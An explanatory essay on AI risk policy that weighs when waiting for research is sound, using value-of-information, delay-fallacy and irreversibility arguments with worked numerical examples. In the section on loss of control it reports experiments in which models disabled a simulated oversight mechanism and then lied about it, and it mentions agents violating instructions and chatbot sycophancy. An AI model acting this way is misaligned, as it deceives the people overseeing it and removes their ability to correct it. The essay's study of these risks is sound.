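# When "more research is needed" is a sound position on AI risk

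## What does a call for more research on AI risk ask for?

Calls for more research are a common response to the perceived dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Almost anyone in the debate can support them, because they don't specify what governments and companies should do until the results arrive. Some supporters want regulation to wait for the results, while others want AI development to wait. Whether either should wait depends partly on facts about AI. It also depends on when people should act on weak evidence and when they should get better evidence first, an older question that decision theorists, economists and philosophers of science have studied for decades.

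The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and operating a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, a mesh of simple calculating units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Because no one writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions, developers cannot fully predict what a new model will do, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output.

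Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. It can come from people misusing a model, which might coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon or help attackers break into the computers behind power grids and banks. It can also come from the AI system's own behaviour. In a loss of control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the systems would need abilities that let them undermine human control, a tendency to use those abilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the chance, for instance with access to cloud computing. Some experts dismiss this scenario, while others consider even human extinction plausible.

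Governments that want to reduce these risks can pass substantive rules, which limit what developers do, or process rules, which regulate how developers work. A substantive rule might forbid the release of a model that gives real help with weapons, or bar AI systems from controlling a power grid. A process rule requires developers to test a model, document the results or report accidents, and a company can comply with it and still release whatever it likes. The distinction is not sharp, because a duty to test becomes a substantive rule once the law also bans the sale of models that fail.

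### Four requests in one sentence

A person who says that more research is needed on AI risk may be asking for any of the following:

- Fund more study. Governments, companies or charities should pay for work on what AI systems can do and how to make them safe. Nothing else has to change.
- Hold back regulation until the results are in. Developers carry on as before, and legislators take the matter up again once they know more.
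- Hold back AI development until the results are in. Developers stop building stronger models, or stop releasing them, until someone has shown that they can do so safely.
- Pass rules that produce the evidence. The law obliges developers to run tests, disclose what they find and report incidents, so that the research has something to work on.

A request for research funding is compatible with any of the other requests. But asking for development to wait is hard to reconcile with asking for regulation to wait, unless developers agree among themselves to hold back. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so delaying development usually takes a rule.

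Some of the evidence on AI risk has to come from rules, because research funding cannot obtain it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, a cost that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a university cannot build one to check a company's findings. The companies also know things that outsiders do not, such as what data they used, which safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Some have in-house models that are stronger than any the public can use. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to call for measures such as safety evaluations, disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reports, which would reveal more of this information.

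One call for more research might read, "We do not know how much AI models help untrained people make biological weapons, so more research is needed." At the start of 2026, the first half of that sentence was a fair account of the science. OpenAI's model o3 had done better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but trials comparing people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet gave mixed results. The earlier trials found little or no effect, but they had small samples and perhaps the wrong participants. A later trial found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon.

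One legislator can conclude from "more research is needed" that no developer should have to guard against a danger nobody has measured. Another can conclude that no developer should release a stronger model until a trial has found no danger. Both might vote to fund the trial, but they disagree about whether lawmakers should wait for the results before requiring safeguards or developers should wait for them before releasing stronger models.

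Some developers have already had to decide what to do when tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's danger threshold for weapons, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-Thinking and called the step precautionary. Both companies still released their models, but they treated the missing evidence as a reason to add protection.

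### Why the bare phrase tells a listener so little

In a 2004 conference abstract, *Further research is needed?*, Vlassov assessed a random sample of 100 systematic reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, the largest organisation that prepares them. These reviews collect and weigh the relevant research on a medical treatment. Ninety-three of the 100 ended with a recommendation along the lines of "more research is needed". The recommendation was no less common where the reviewers had found enough data to judge the treatment ineffective.

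The last finding is the most damaging, because if reviewers write the same sentence after a clear negative result as after an inconclusive one, a reader cannot tell from the sentence which kind of result they had. The study is limited, though. A single person did the rating, Vlassov gave no separate figures for the ineffective treatments, and with a sample of 100 the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

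A larger count supports this. *How useful are Cochrane reviews in identifying research needs?* (Clarke, Clarke and Clarke, 2007) examined all 2,535 reviews in the last Cochrane Library issue of 2005. Only 82 of them (3.2%) stated that no more research was needed or feasible. The paper also recorded what the reviews specified for further research, ignoring remarks that merely asked for "more trials" or "better research". It found that 82% of the reviews specified a particular intervention to test, 52% an outcome to measure and 30% a type of patient to recruit. Only 17% specified all three, and 12% specified none.

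Clarke and colleagues viewed this more favorably than Vlassov did, calling the reviews a rich source of suggestions. Both views can be right, because Cochrane reviewers nearly always want more research and mostly have some treatment in mind, but seldom give enough detail to design a trial.

A call for research on AI risk needs the same details. "Study whether AI helps people make weapons" becomes a research project once somebody states which model to test, whether its safeguards are on, whether the participants are novices or trained biologists, and what counts as success, such as completing a laboratory procedure. The choice of participants matters because experts still dispute whether the dangerous abilities of AI models mainly speed up people who already have the skills or mainly help people without them get started. A trial with one group would not settle the question for the other.

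### The evidence dilemma

Even a well-specified study may finish too late to be useful. In 2026, two international bodies published reports that give prominence to this problem, which both call the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks producing ineffective rules, but waiting for strong evidence risks acting too late.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI safety summit that governments held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Its second edition, published in February 2026, was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, and it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

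The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July. The General Assembly had set up the panel of 40 experts the year before. The report's summary mostly stresses the danger of waiting for evidence, since policymakers need it but may have missed their chance to act by the time they have it. The report later adds that deciding now means deciding with insufficient scientific grounding. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" after listing partial remedies, including tests that developers cannot pass with memorised answers, deeper access for trusted outside evaluators, and tracking of how a system behaves once people use it.

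The agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the United Nations panel cites the earlier report as its source for the dilemma. But the panel's members come from every region, including China, Russia and the United States, and they affirmed that they broadly agree with the text.

Both bodies regard some harms as established. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of risks to cybersecurity. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. The United Nations panel also lists cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, along with damage to mental health from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever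 the user believes. The panel refers to documented deaths linked to sycophancy, but the cases it describes rest largely on allegations in lawsuits and on congressional testimony.

Researchers can also know that a harm occurs without knowing how large it is. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common AI-generated abuse is. They also could not tell how much AI had contributed to the rise in cyberattacks, since better detection would also increase the number of recorded attacks. None of these established harms is yet the kind of catastrophe that people disagree about when they debate AI risk.

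The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. The United Nations panel holds that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs, but that science does not yet understand the actual extent of the risk or the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Bengio and colleagues point out that a novice still has to find equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Evidence is lacking partly because a realistic trial could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore test people on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and have to guess how far the results apply to weapons work.

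Loss of control is the most uncertain of these risks. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on work published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities. Their evidence for the risk came from theory and from laboratory experiments, in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The United Nations panel found that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that cases of AI agents violating their instructions are accumulating. Someone can accept both sets of findings and still be unsure how soon loss of control might occur.

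Comparing the two texts suggests how quickly such assessments age. In February the best example of AI finding software flaws was a competition in which one system had found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. By July the United Nations panel described models that had found many unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks. With help from such models, Firefox's makers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

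Evidence about the rules is scarce too. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding law to voluntary company promises, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. People who want to delay regulation can fairly cite this gap. But much of the evidence on how a rule works comes from places where it is already in force, so the wait for evidence could last indefinitely.

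The dilemma does not settle whether a government should act now or wait for more evidence. The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but at the launch António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, Bengio commented that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but science rarely offers guarantees about any new technology, and the remark settles little until someone states how much assurance would be enough. An opponent of early rules could just as fairly quote the February report's warning about ineffective and harmful interventions.

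### What a sound call has to answer

Suppose a legislator proposes to delay a decision on biological safeguards until a trial of how much AI helps novices is finished. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has helped fund the trial, which had reported no results by February 2026. Before agreeing to wait, a colleague should ask what people would learn from it. The trial could show whether novices with certain models get further than novices without them. It would provide much less evidence about trained biologists or the next generation of models.

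The colleague should also ask whether the trial's result would change the legislator's decision. If the legislator would oppose safeguards even after a clear positive result, or demand them even after a clear negative one, the trial may still be worth running, but it is not a reason to delay the decision.

Timing also matters, because earlier trials of this sort went out of date quickly as models improved. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. According to the official page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, its next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. At that pace, task length would double roughly one and a half to two and a half times between the two assessments.

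The legislator also has to choose an interim measure, meaning the rule or absence of a rule in force while research is under way. Some interim measure will apply even if nobody debates it. For biological misuse in 2025, developers largely made the choice themselves by putting filters on their models, mostly without a law requiring it.

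## When is information worth waiting for?

Waiting for a study makes sense if the expected improvement to the decision outweighs the harm from the delay. Decision theorists call that expected improvement the value of information. It depends on both the study and the decision, so a scientifically excellent trial can still have no value to a legislator voting on a particular rule.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) set out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Their decision maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, gives each state a probability, and puts a value on every combination of action and state. Without a study, the best action is the one with the highest expected value, which is the average of its values across the states, weighted by probability. A study's result changes the probabilities, which may make a different action best.

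Raiffa and Schlaifer define the value of a study's result as the difference in expected payoff, under the updated probabilities, between the action that now looks best and the action the decision maker would have taken without the study. If the two actions are the same, the result has no value. The expected value of the study is the average value of the results it might produce, weighted by their probabilities, and its net gain is that average minus the cost of the study. A study therefore has no value for a decision unless at least one possible result would change the choice.

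In one of their examples, a clinic director must decide whether to replace an old drug with a new one that has side effects. The director would switch only if the new drug's cure rate beat the old one's by a certain margin. A trial might make the estimate of the cure rate much more precise, but if the director would switch after every plausible result, the trial cannot help with this choice. The director can measure the drawbacks of a trial by how many patients it cures or fails to cure, rather than in money.

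### Perfect information as an upper limit

In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard asked what a company should pay a clairvoyant who could remove an uncertainty completely. The answer is useful because no real study of a question can be worth more than a perfect answer to it. Howard compared the idea to the Carnot engine, the idealised engine against which engineers judge real ones. Howard and Matheson (1984) included the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

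In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company does best to bid 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own costs before bidding would raise its expected profit by only about 0.01, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it.

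Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own costs, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival bid can win the contract whenever it wants to by bidding slightly lower. A company that knows only its own costs can avoid contracts that would lose money, but still can't tell whether it will win. So the largest uncertainty is not necessarily the one to study first.

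Howard also warned against measuring information by probability alone, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication does. By that measure, news that you have lost all your money on the stock market contains as much information as equally unlikely news that you are having whale steak for supper.

### An invented example

Suppose that legislators are considering a rule that would make developers add safeguards to a certain kind of AI model. The numbers in this example are invented, not estimates about real AI systems. Without the rule, the models will do 1,000 units of harm over the coming period if they are dangerous and none if they are safe. The rule costs 10 units over the same period and prevents all the harm.

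Without the rule, the expected harm is the probability of danger multiplied by 1,000. The rule is worth its cost when that product exceeds 10, which happens when the probability exceeds 1%. This is the break-even probability, the probability of harm at which the expected benefit of a protective measure equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the rule ÷ harm it would prevent = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

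Suppose the legislators put the chance of danger at 2%. The expected harm without the rule is 20, so if they have to decide today, they should adopt the rule and pay 10. A perfect, instant study would have a 98% chance of showing that the models are safe, which would save them the 10. Perfect information is therefore worth 9.8, and no study of this question could be worth more to them.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Imagine 10,000 situations like this one, of which 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe. The test flags 160 of the dangerous cases and 980 of the safe ones. It clears the other 40 dangerous cases and 8,820 safe ones.

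After a clean result, the chance of danger is 40 in 8,860, or about 0.45%. That is below the break-even probability, so the legislators should drop the rule. After a flag, the chance is 160 in 1,140, or about 14%, and they should keep it. The test has value because one of the two results would change their choice. That value is about 4.9 units, half that of a perfect study.

Now suppose the test catches only 40% of dangerous cases and still wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It clears 8,940 cases, including 120 of the 200 dangerous ones, so the chance of danger after a clean result is about 1.3%. The legislators should still adopt the rule at that level of risk, and they should also adopt it after a flag, which would raise the chance to about 7.5%. Since they should do the same thing either way, the test is worthless for this decision. If they dropped the rule after every clean result, their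 expected costs would rise from 10 to about 13.

A clean result from the weaker test lowers the 2% chance of danger by a third. A journal might reasonably publish that evidence, but the reduction is too small to bring the chance below the break-even probability. With the same rate of false alarms, a test would have to catch more than about 55% of dangerous cases to be useful here.

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test. Legislators who put the chance of danger at 0.5% would not adopt the rule without more evidence. The weaker test has some value for them, because a flag would raise the chance to about 2%, enough to change their minds. The stronger test is worthless to anyone who starts at 10%, because a clean result would still leave the chance at about 2.4%, and they would adopt the rule anyway. That test can change the decision only for people who start between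 about 0.13% and 4.3%. So two legislators who fully understand a test can still disagree about whether it is worth having.

It is a mistake to treat a clean result as proof of safety. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2005) lists as a myth the belief that scientists will find any serious risk if they look for it. Even the better test in this example misses one dangerous case in five. A clean result from that test justifies dropping the rule only because danger was fairly unlikely to begin with and the rule has drawbacks.

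### Results that change nothing

The formal definition assumes that people make good use of what they learn. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. In practice, a result may not change a decision even when it should.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that evaluated an AI agent it had deployed. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that an evaluation is useful only if its result affects what gets repaired. Over five months, findings arrived every fortnight, but the company changed its production system only three times. The paper takes this as a sign that the capacity to make repairs was scarcer than information, but acknowledges that the company may have just preferred to bundle its changes into a few releases. In either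 case, evaluating the agent twice a week would probably have added little.

People also wait for information they do not need. Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007), in *Weighing waiting*, discuss experiments in which participants put off a decision to obtain a fact that would not have changed their choice had they known it from the start. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think uncertainty hides people's real preferences from them, while others think people know what they prefer but lack confidence in it. Legislators may differ from experimental participants, but they also have plenty of reason to lack confidence when they vote on an unfamiliar technology.

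As a precaution, evaluators can write down how they will use a result before it arrives. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting tests of AI systems, evaluators would state which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as holding back a release. In the invented example, the plan would be to drop the rule after a clean result and keep it after a flag. Writing a plan for the weaker test at 2% would show that the rule should be kept after either result.

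### The delay fallacy

The discussion so far has assumed that studies take no time. Under that assumption, more information can never make a careful decision maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore the result. This may be why waiting for evidence sounds so harmless, but the mathematics only compares the same decision made with and without a study. It doesn't account for what happens in the world while the study is running.

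In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) identifies ten bad arguments that are common in public debates about risk. One of them, the delay fallacy, starts from the premise "If we wait we will know more about X" and concludes that nobody should decide about X now. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow. The problem can get worse in the meantime, so an early decision based on poor information can turn out better than a late one based on good information.

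Hansson adds that research will not resolve some uncertainty, at least not soon. Some questions sound scientific but science cannot answer them, and new results often create new uncertainty by revealing mechanisms nobody had considered. His most important point is that there is always more to learn, however long people have already waited, so someone who once accepts the argument for waiting has no reason to reject it next year. He therefore considers the argument one of the most dangerous fallacies for anyone who wants to reduce risk.

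Delay can also make the eventual decision less effective, which is one side of the evidence dilemma. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), this is a particular danger with AI because many AI systems behave like other complex systems, in which effects can spread quickly.

None of this shows that legislators should always act at once. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2013), who published excerpts from Hansson's essay on her blog, commented that each of his fallacies has a converse. The converse of the delay fallacy would be to argue that people should decide now because waiting does harm. That argument also fails, because a short delay may do very little harm and prevent a serious mistake.

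*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast AI development should go when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In the model, a delay late in development is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as AI systems become more capable. But later research cannot undo a breach of the risk limit that happened before the learning began. Across ten versions of the model, rules that moved computing power into safety research early lowered risk most consistently.

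### Adding time to the example

Comparing the losses from waiting with the benefit of knowing requires an assumption about how long the study takes. Suppose the study is perfect but takes a quarter of the period. Harm and the rule's cost both accrue evenly, so a quarter of the period brings a quarter of each. The legislators can lift the rule for free as soon as the results arrive.

If the chance of danger is again 2%, having the rule in force during the study means a loss of 2.5. For the rest of the period, the legislators will need the rule only if the models turn out to be dangerous, which adds a 2% chance of losing another 7.5, or an expected loss of 0.15. The total is 2.65. Without the rule during the study, the expected harm in that time is a quarter of 20, or 5. Adding the same 0.15 gives a total of 5.15, almost twice as much.

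At a 0.5% chance of danger, the order reverses. Studying without the rule costs about 1.29, while studying under it costs about 2.54, nearly all of which comes from the rule itself.

| Chance of danger | Rule throughout, no study | No rule, no study | Study under the rule | Study without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 20 | 2.65 | 5.15 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 2.54 | 1.29 |

These totals leave out the price of the study. If it is cheap, the legislators should run it at either probability, but they should adopt the rule in the meantime only at 2%. Whether to run the study and whether to adopt the rule meanwhile are separate decisions. The decision about the rule depends on whether the chance of danger today is above or below 1%. The length of the study does not affect that decision, because a longer study increases the harm and the cost of the rule in the same proportion. The value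 of the study depends on its length, accuracy and price.

Debates often merge the two choices by leaving out one of the options. At 2%, studying under the rule costs only 2.65. An opponent of the rule could omit that option and point out, correctly, that studying first without the rule costs 5.15 while adopting the rule for the whole period costs 10, which makes waiting look sensible. At 0.5%, studying without the rule costs only 1.29, but a supporter of the rule could omit that option and compare studying under the rule (2.54) with doing nothing (5).

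The case for waiting without protection is weaker when the study is long or the test is inaccurate. At 2%, if the study takes more than about half the period, waiting for it without the rule leads to a larger expected loss than keeping the rule throughout and learning nothing. If legislators at 2% instead spend a quarter of the period waiting for the test that catches only 40% of dangerous cases, they incur an expected harm of 5 and then have to adopt the rule whatever the result, which adds 7.5. The total of 12.5 is worse than the 10 from adopting the rule at the start.

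Researchers have applied this kind of accounting to chemicals, where the choice is between a slow, accurate toxicity test and faster, rougher ones. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), several of whom work at the US Environmental Protection Agency, weigh a test's accuracy, speed and price, and include the losses caused by delay.

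A related paper, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, ties the benefits of toxicity tests to the risk findings they make possible. These benefits include preventing harm from future exposures and recovering the economic value of chemicals that had wrongly caused concern. The framework counts only the time the tests take, not the time needed to analyse the data or issue regulations. Legislators deciding whether to wait should count all of it. A three-month trial may delay a rule by much more than three months, so the quarter of the period in the example has to be measured up to the point when the rule can change.

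### What the example assumes away

The study in the example always delivers a result. Suppose instead that at 2% there is a one-in-three chance that it never does, and that legislators without a rule keep waiting until the period ends. Their expected cost rises from 5.15 to about 10.1, slightly more than the rule would have cost for the whole period. If the rule is in force during the study, the expected cost with the same risk of failure is about 5.1. Legislators therefore have more reason to set a good interim measure when the research is unreliable. They also have more reason to set a date on which they will decide with whatever evidence they have.

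The example also takes as given that the chance of danger is 2% and that the test catches 80% of dangerous cases. Tests of real AI models seldom have such well-established error rates. In *From the casino to the jungle*, Hansson (2009) uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating every uncertainty as if the odds were as well known as those at a roulette table. He considers probabilistic risk analysis useful, but wants engineers to supplement it with safety factors and multiple barriers, which also protect against dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability.

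The break-even probability is easier to use than a full calculation, because legislators need to know only whether the chance of danger is above or below it. Legislators who put the chance at 3% and 30% can agree on that. If one believes it is 2% and another 0.5%, both should still support a cheap study, but they will disagree about the interim measure, and the example can't be used to determine who is right.

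Finally, every step in the example is reversible. Legislators can lift the rule without any loss, and a rule adopted after the study stops all further harm. In practice, a rule may be hard to repeal once companies and agencies have adapted to it, and a developer that has released a model for public download cannot take back the copies.

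## What if some mistakes cannot be undone?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish it for download next year, so holding back leaves both choices open. Economists assign extra value to a reversible choice when people expect to learn more. This extra value, called option value, is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

The idea comes from a dispute about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people could develop but never restore. They showed that preserving it is worth more to a decision maker who expects to learn about its benefits than to one who ignores the chance to learn. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result in the same year, and both results hold even if the decision maker doesn't dislike risk.

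Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. The dam would earn 10 units in each of two periods. The intact valley is worth 8 in the first period and either 2 or 16 in the second, with equal probability, for an average of 9. If the government will never learn which value is correct, it should build at once, for a total of 20. Waiting one period before building would yield 18, and keeping the valley for both periods would yield an average of 17.

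Now suppose the government will learn the valley's value just before the second period. If it waits, it can then build if the valley is worth 2 or keep the valley if it is worth 16. Waiting therefore brings 8 in the first period and an average of 13 in the second, for a total of 21. Without the chance to learn, waiting was worth 18. The difference of 3 is the option value, and it is enough to make waiting better than building. But if the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it should build at once, because it would get 10 in the first period and still average 13 in the second.

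In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls the value of waiting for more information "quasi-option value". It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People who argue for a delay often establish the first two conditions but assume the third.

Irreversible harm lowers the chance of danger at which the legislators in the earlier example need the rule during the study, which was 1%. Suppose people copy any dangerous models released during the study, so the models will do all 1,000 units of harm whatever the legislators do later. At a 0.5% chance of danger, the expected loss is then 5 units if they study without the rule and still about 2.54 if they study with it. The rule is worth having during the study whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.25%.

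### When learning does not call for caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with all-or-nothing choices, or with benefits that rise in a straight line. Many decisions are about how much to do, and each additional step adds less benefit. Larry Epstein published a more general test for such cases in 1980. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it.

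The test depends on how the future value of doing slightly more of the activity today varies with what people will believe later. Better research spreads those later beliefs out, so that people end up closer to certainty in one direction or the other. If the value is a concave function of belief, meaning its graph bends downwards, this spreading lowers its average and people should do less today. The graph can also bend upwards, in which case they should do more.

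In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examine whether people should consume less of a possibly toxic substance now because research will later show how toxic it is. In their model, people consume the substance in two periods, and researchers learn how toxic it is between them. Part of the first period's consumption stays in the environment, and the damage depends on the total.

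People with better information will make better choices in the second period, so they can expect to be better off then and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their second-period consumption will also depend more on what the research finds. That makes the future look more uncertain today, which gives careful people more reason to make sacrifices now.

Which effect wins depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists measure risk aversion by how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. They use the term prudence for the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better information justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a common textbook case, a single number γ describes people's attitude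 to risk, and at consumption c the condition becomes:

prudence > 2 × risk aversion, or (γ + 1) ÷ c > 2γ ÷ c, or γ < 1

Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold. At γ = 1, learning makes no difference unless irreversibility affects the decision. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why expected learning hardly mattered in several well-known climate models that used that value.

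They then made the damage irreversible by limiting how fast people can reduce the stock of the substance. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, the prospect of fairly informative research cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this limit, and to below 2 with it. With γ = 2 the effects conflicted, and more information could raise or lower consumption when the limit applied.

Narain and colleagues, including Fisher from the 1974 paper, replied that Gollier's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the case for caution holds more widely. They argued that the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. The economists therefore disagree mainly about how common the exceptions are.

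A known chance of harm remains just as strong a reason for protection, because Gollier's result is only about whether expected research adds a further reason. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies fairly directly to a decision that is close to all-or-nothing, such as whether to publish a model for download. It is less certain to apply to how much computing power a developer should spend on training next year.

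### Rules can be hard to undo too

Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait before regulating. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) compares two kinds. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to emit less now. But equipment for controlling pollution is expensive and has little other use, so the money spent on it is lost if the pollution turns out to be harmless. This is a reason to invest less in control until more is known.

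Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that companies usually cannot recover money they have invested, but can often delay investing. An uncertain future therefore gives them a reason to wait, as it does a conservationist. A company ordered to build secure data centres, or to redesign a product around a licensing scheme, loses the option to wait.

Suppose companies must pay 6 of the rule's 10 units on the first day and cannot get them back, while the other 4 accrue evenly as before. If the harm can still be stopped after the study, then at a 2% chance of danger, studying under the rule costs about 7.06 units and studying without it about 5.18. The rule was the better choice at 2% when its whole cost accrued evenly. The table gives the chance of danger above which the rule is worth having during the study.

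| What cannot be undone | Break-even probability during the study |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| The harm | 0.25% |
| 6 of the 10 units the rule costs | 2.7% |
| Both | 0.7% |

In the last row, irreversible harm still matters more than the sunk cost because the possible harm is so large. If the rule were more expensive or the harm smaller, the sunk cost could matter more. Anyone who appeals to irreversibility should therefore say how much would be lost on each side, not just that one side's losses are permanent.

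Both kinds of irreversibility tend to grow as a technology spreads. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its effects to tell which changes are needed. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He therefore favoured decisions that people can correct cheaply if they prove wrong.

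The dilemma is worst if people can learn the technology's effects only by using it. If they can learn them beforehand, they can postpone widespread use without giving up that knowledge. Economists who have modelled AI regulation give different advice largely because they make different assumptions about this.

### Learning by waiting

Learning by waiting means discovering a technology's dangers as time passes, without using it more widely. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be headed for a disaster, after which it does damage wherever people use it. Some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back.

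In this model, a sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. This loss is the chance that a disaster strikes at that moment, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times what the sector loses if it is stuck. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero, and each should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive.

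As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more sectors should switch to the new technology. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance of disaster and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage in a sector is one to five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

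A better technology should be adopted more slowly, at least if the possible damage is larger than the technology's output. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Another is that when output grows fast, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

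The delays are long largely because learning is slow. With these numbers, 20 uneventful years lower the chance of disaster from 20% to only about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. The 40- or 60-year delays are not forecasts for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the values are.

Their assumption about learning also has the odd consequence that a disaster is equally likely to strike, and to reveal the danger, whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk, or might teach people things they could not learn otherwise. In the second case, trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile.

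### Learning by doing

In learning by doing, people discover a technology's dangers only by developing or using it further. The economist Joshua Gans built a model on this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), in response to Acemoglu and Lensman. In the model, a planner decides in each of two periods how widely society will use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so full adoption always reveals the harm.

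Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Partial adoption scales both down. The planner counts the second period at 0.9 of its value. These numbers are invented too. Let p be the chance that AI is harmful.

A planner who will learn nothing compares the benefit of 1 with the expected damage of 4p, and adopts if p is below 25%.

If the planner can learn and can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period yields 1 − 4p. In the second period the planner withdraws harmful AI, for a payoff of 0, and keeps safe AI, for a payoff of 1. The expected total is:

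(1 − 4p) + 0.9 × (1 − p) = 1.9 − 4.9p

This is positive as long as p is below 1.9 ÷ 4.9, or about 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second from knowing whether to continue. The January 2024 draft of the paper has a minus sign in the formula for this limit where its algebra gives a plus. The minus sign would put the limit at 61%, which cannot be right because full adoption loses 0.55 at a 50% chance of harm.

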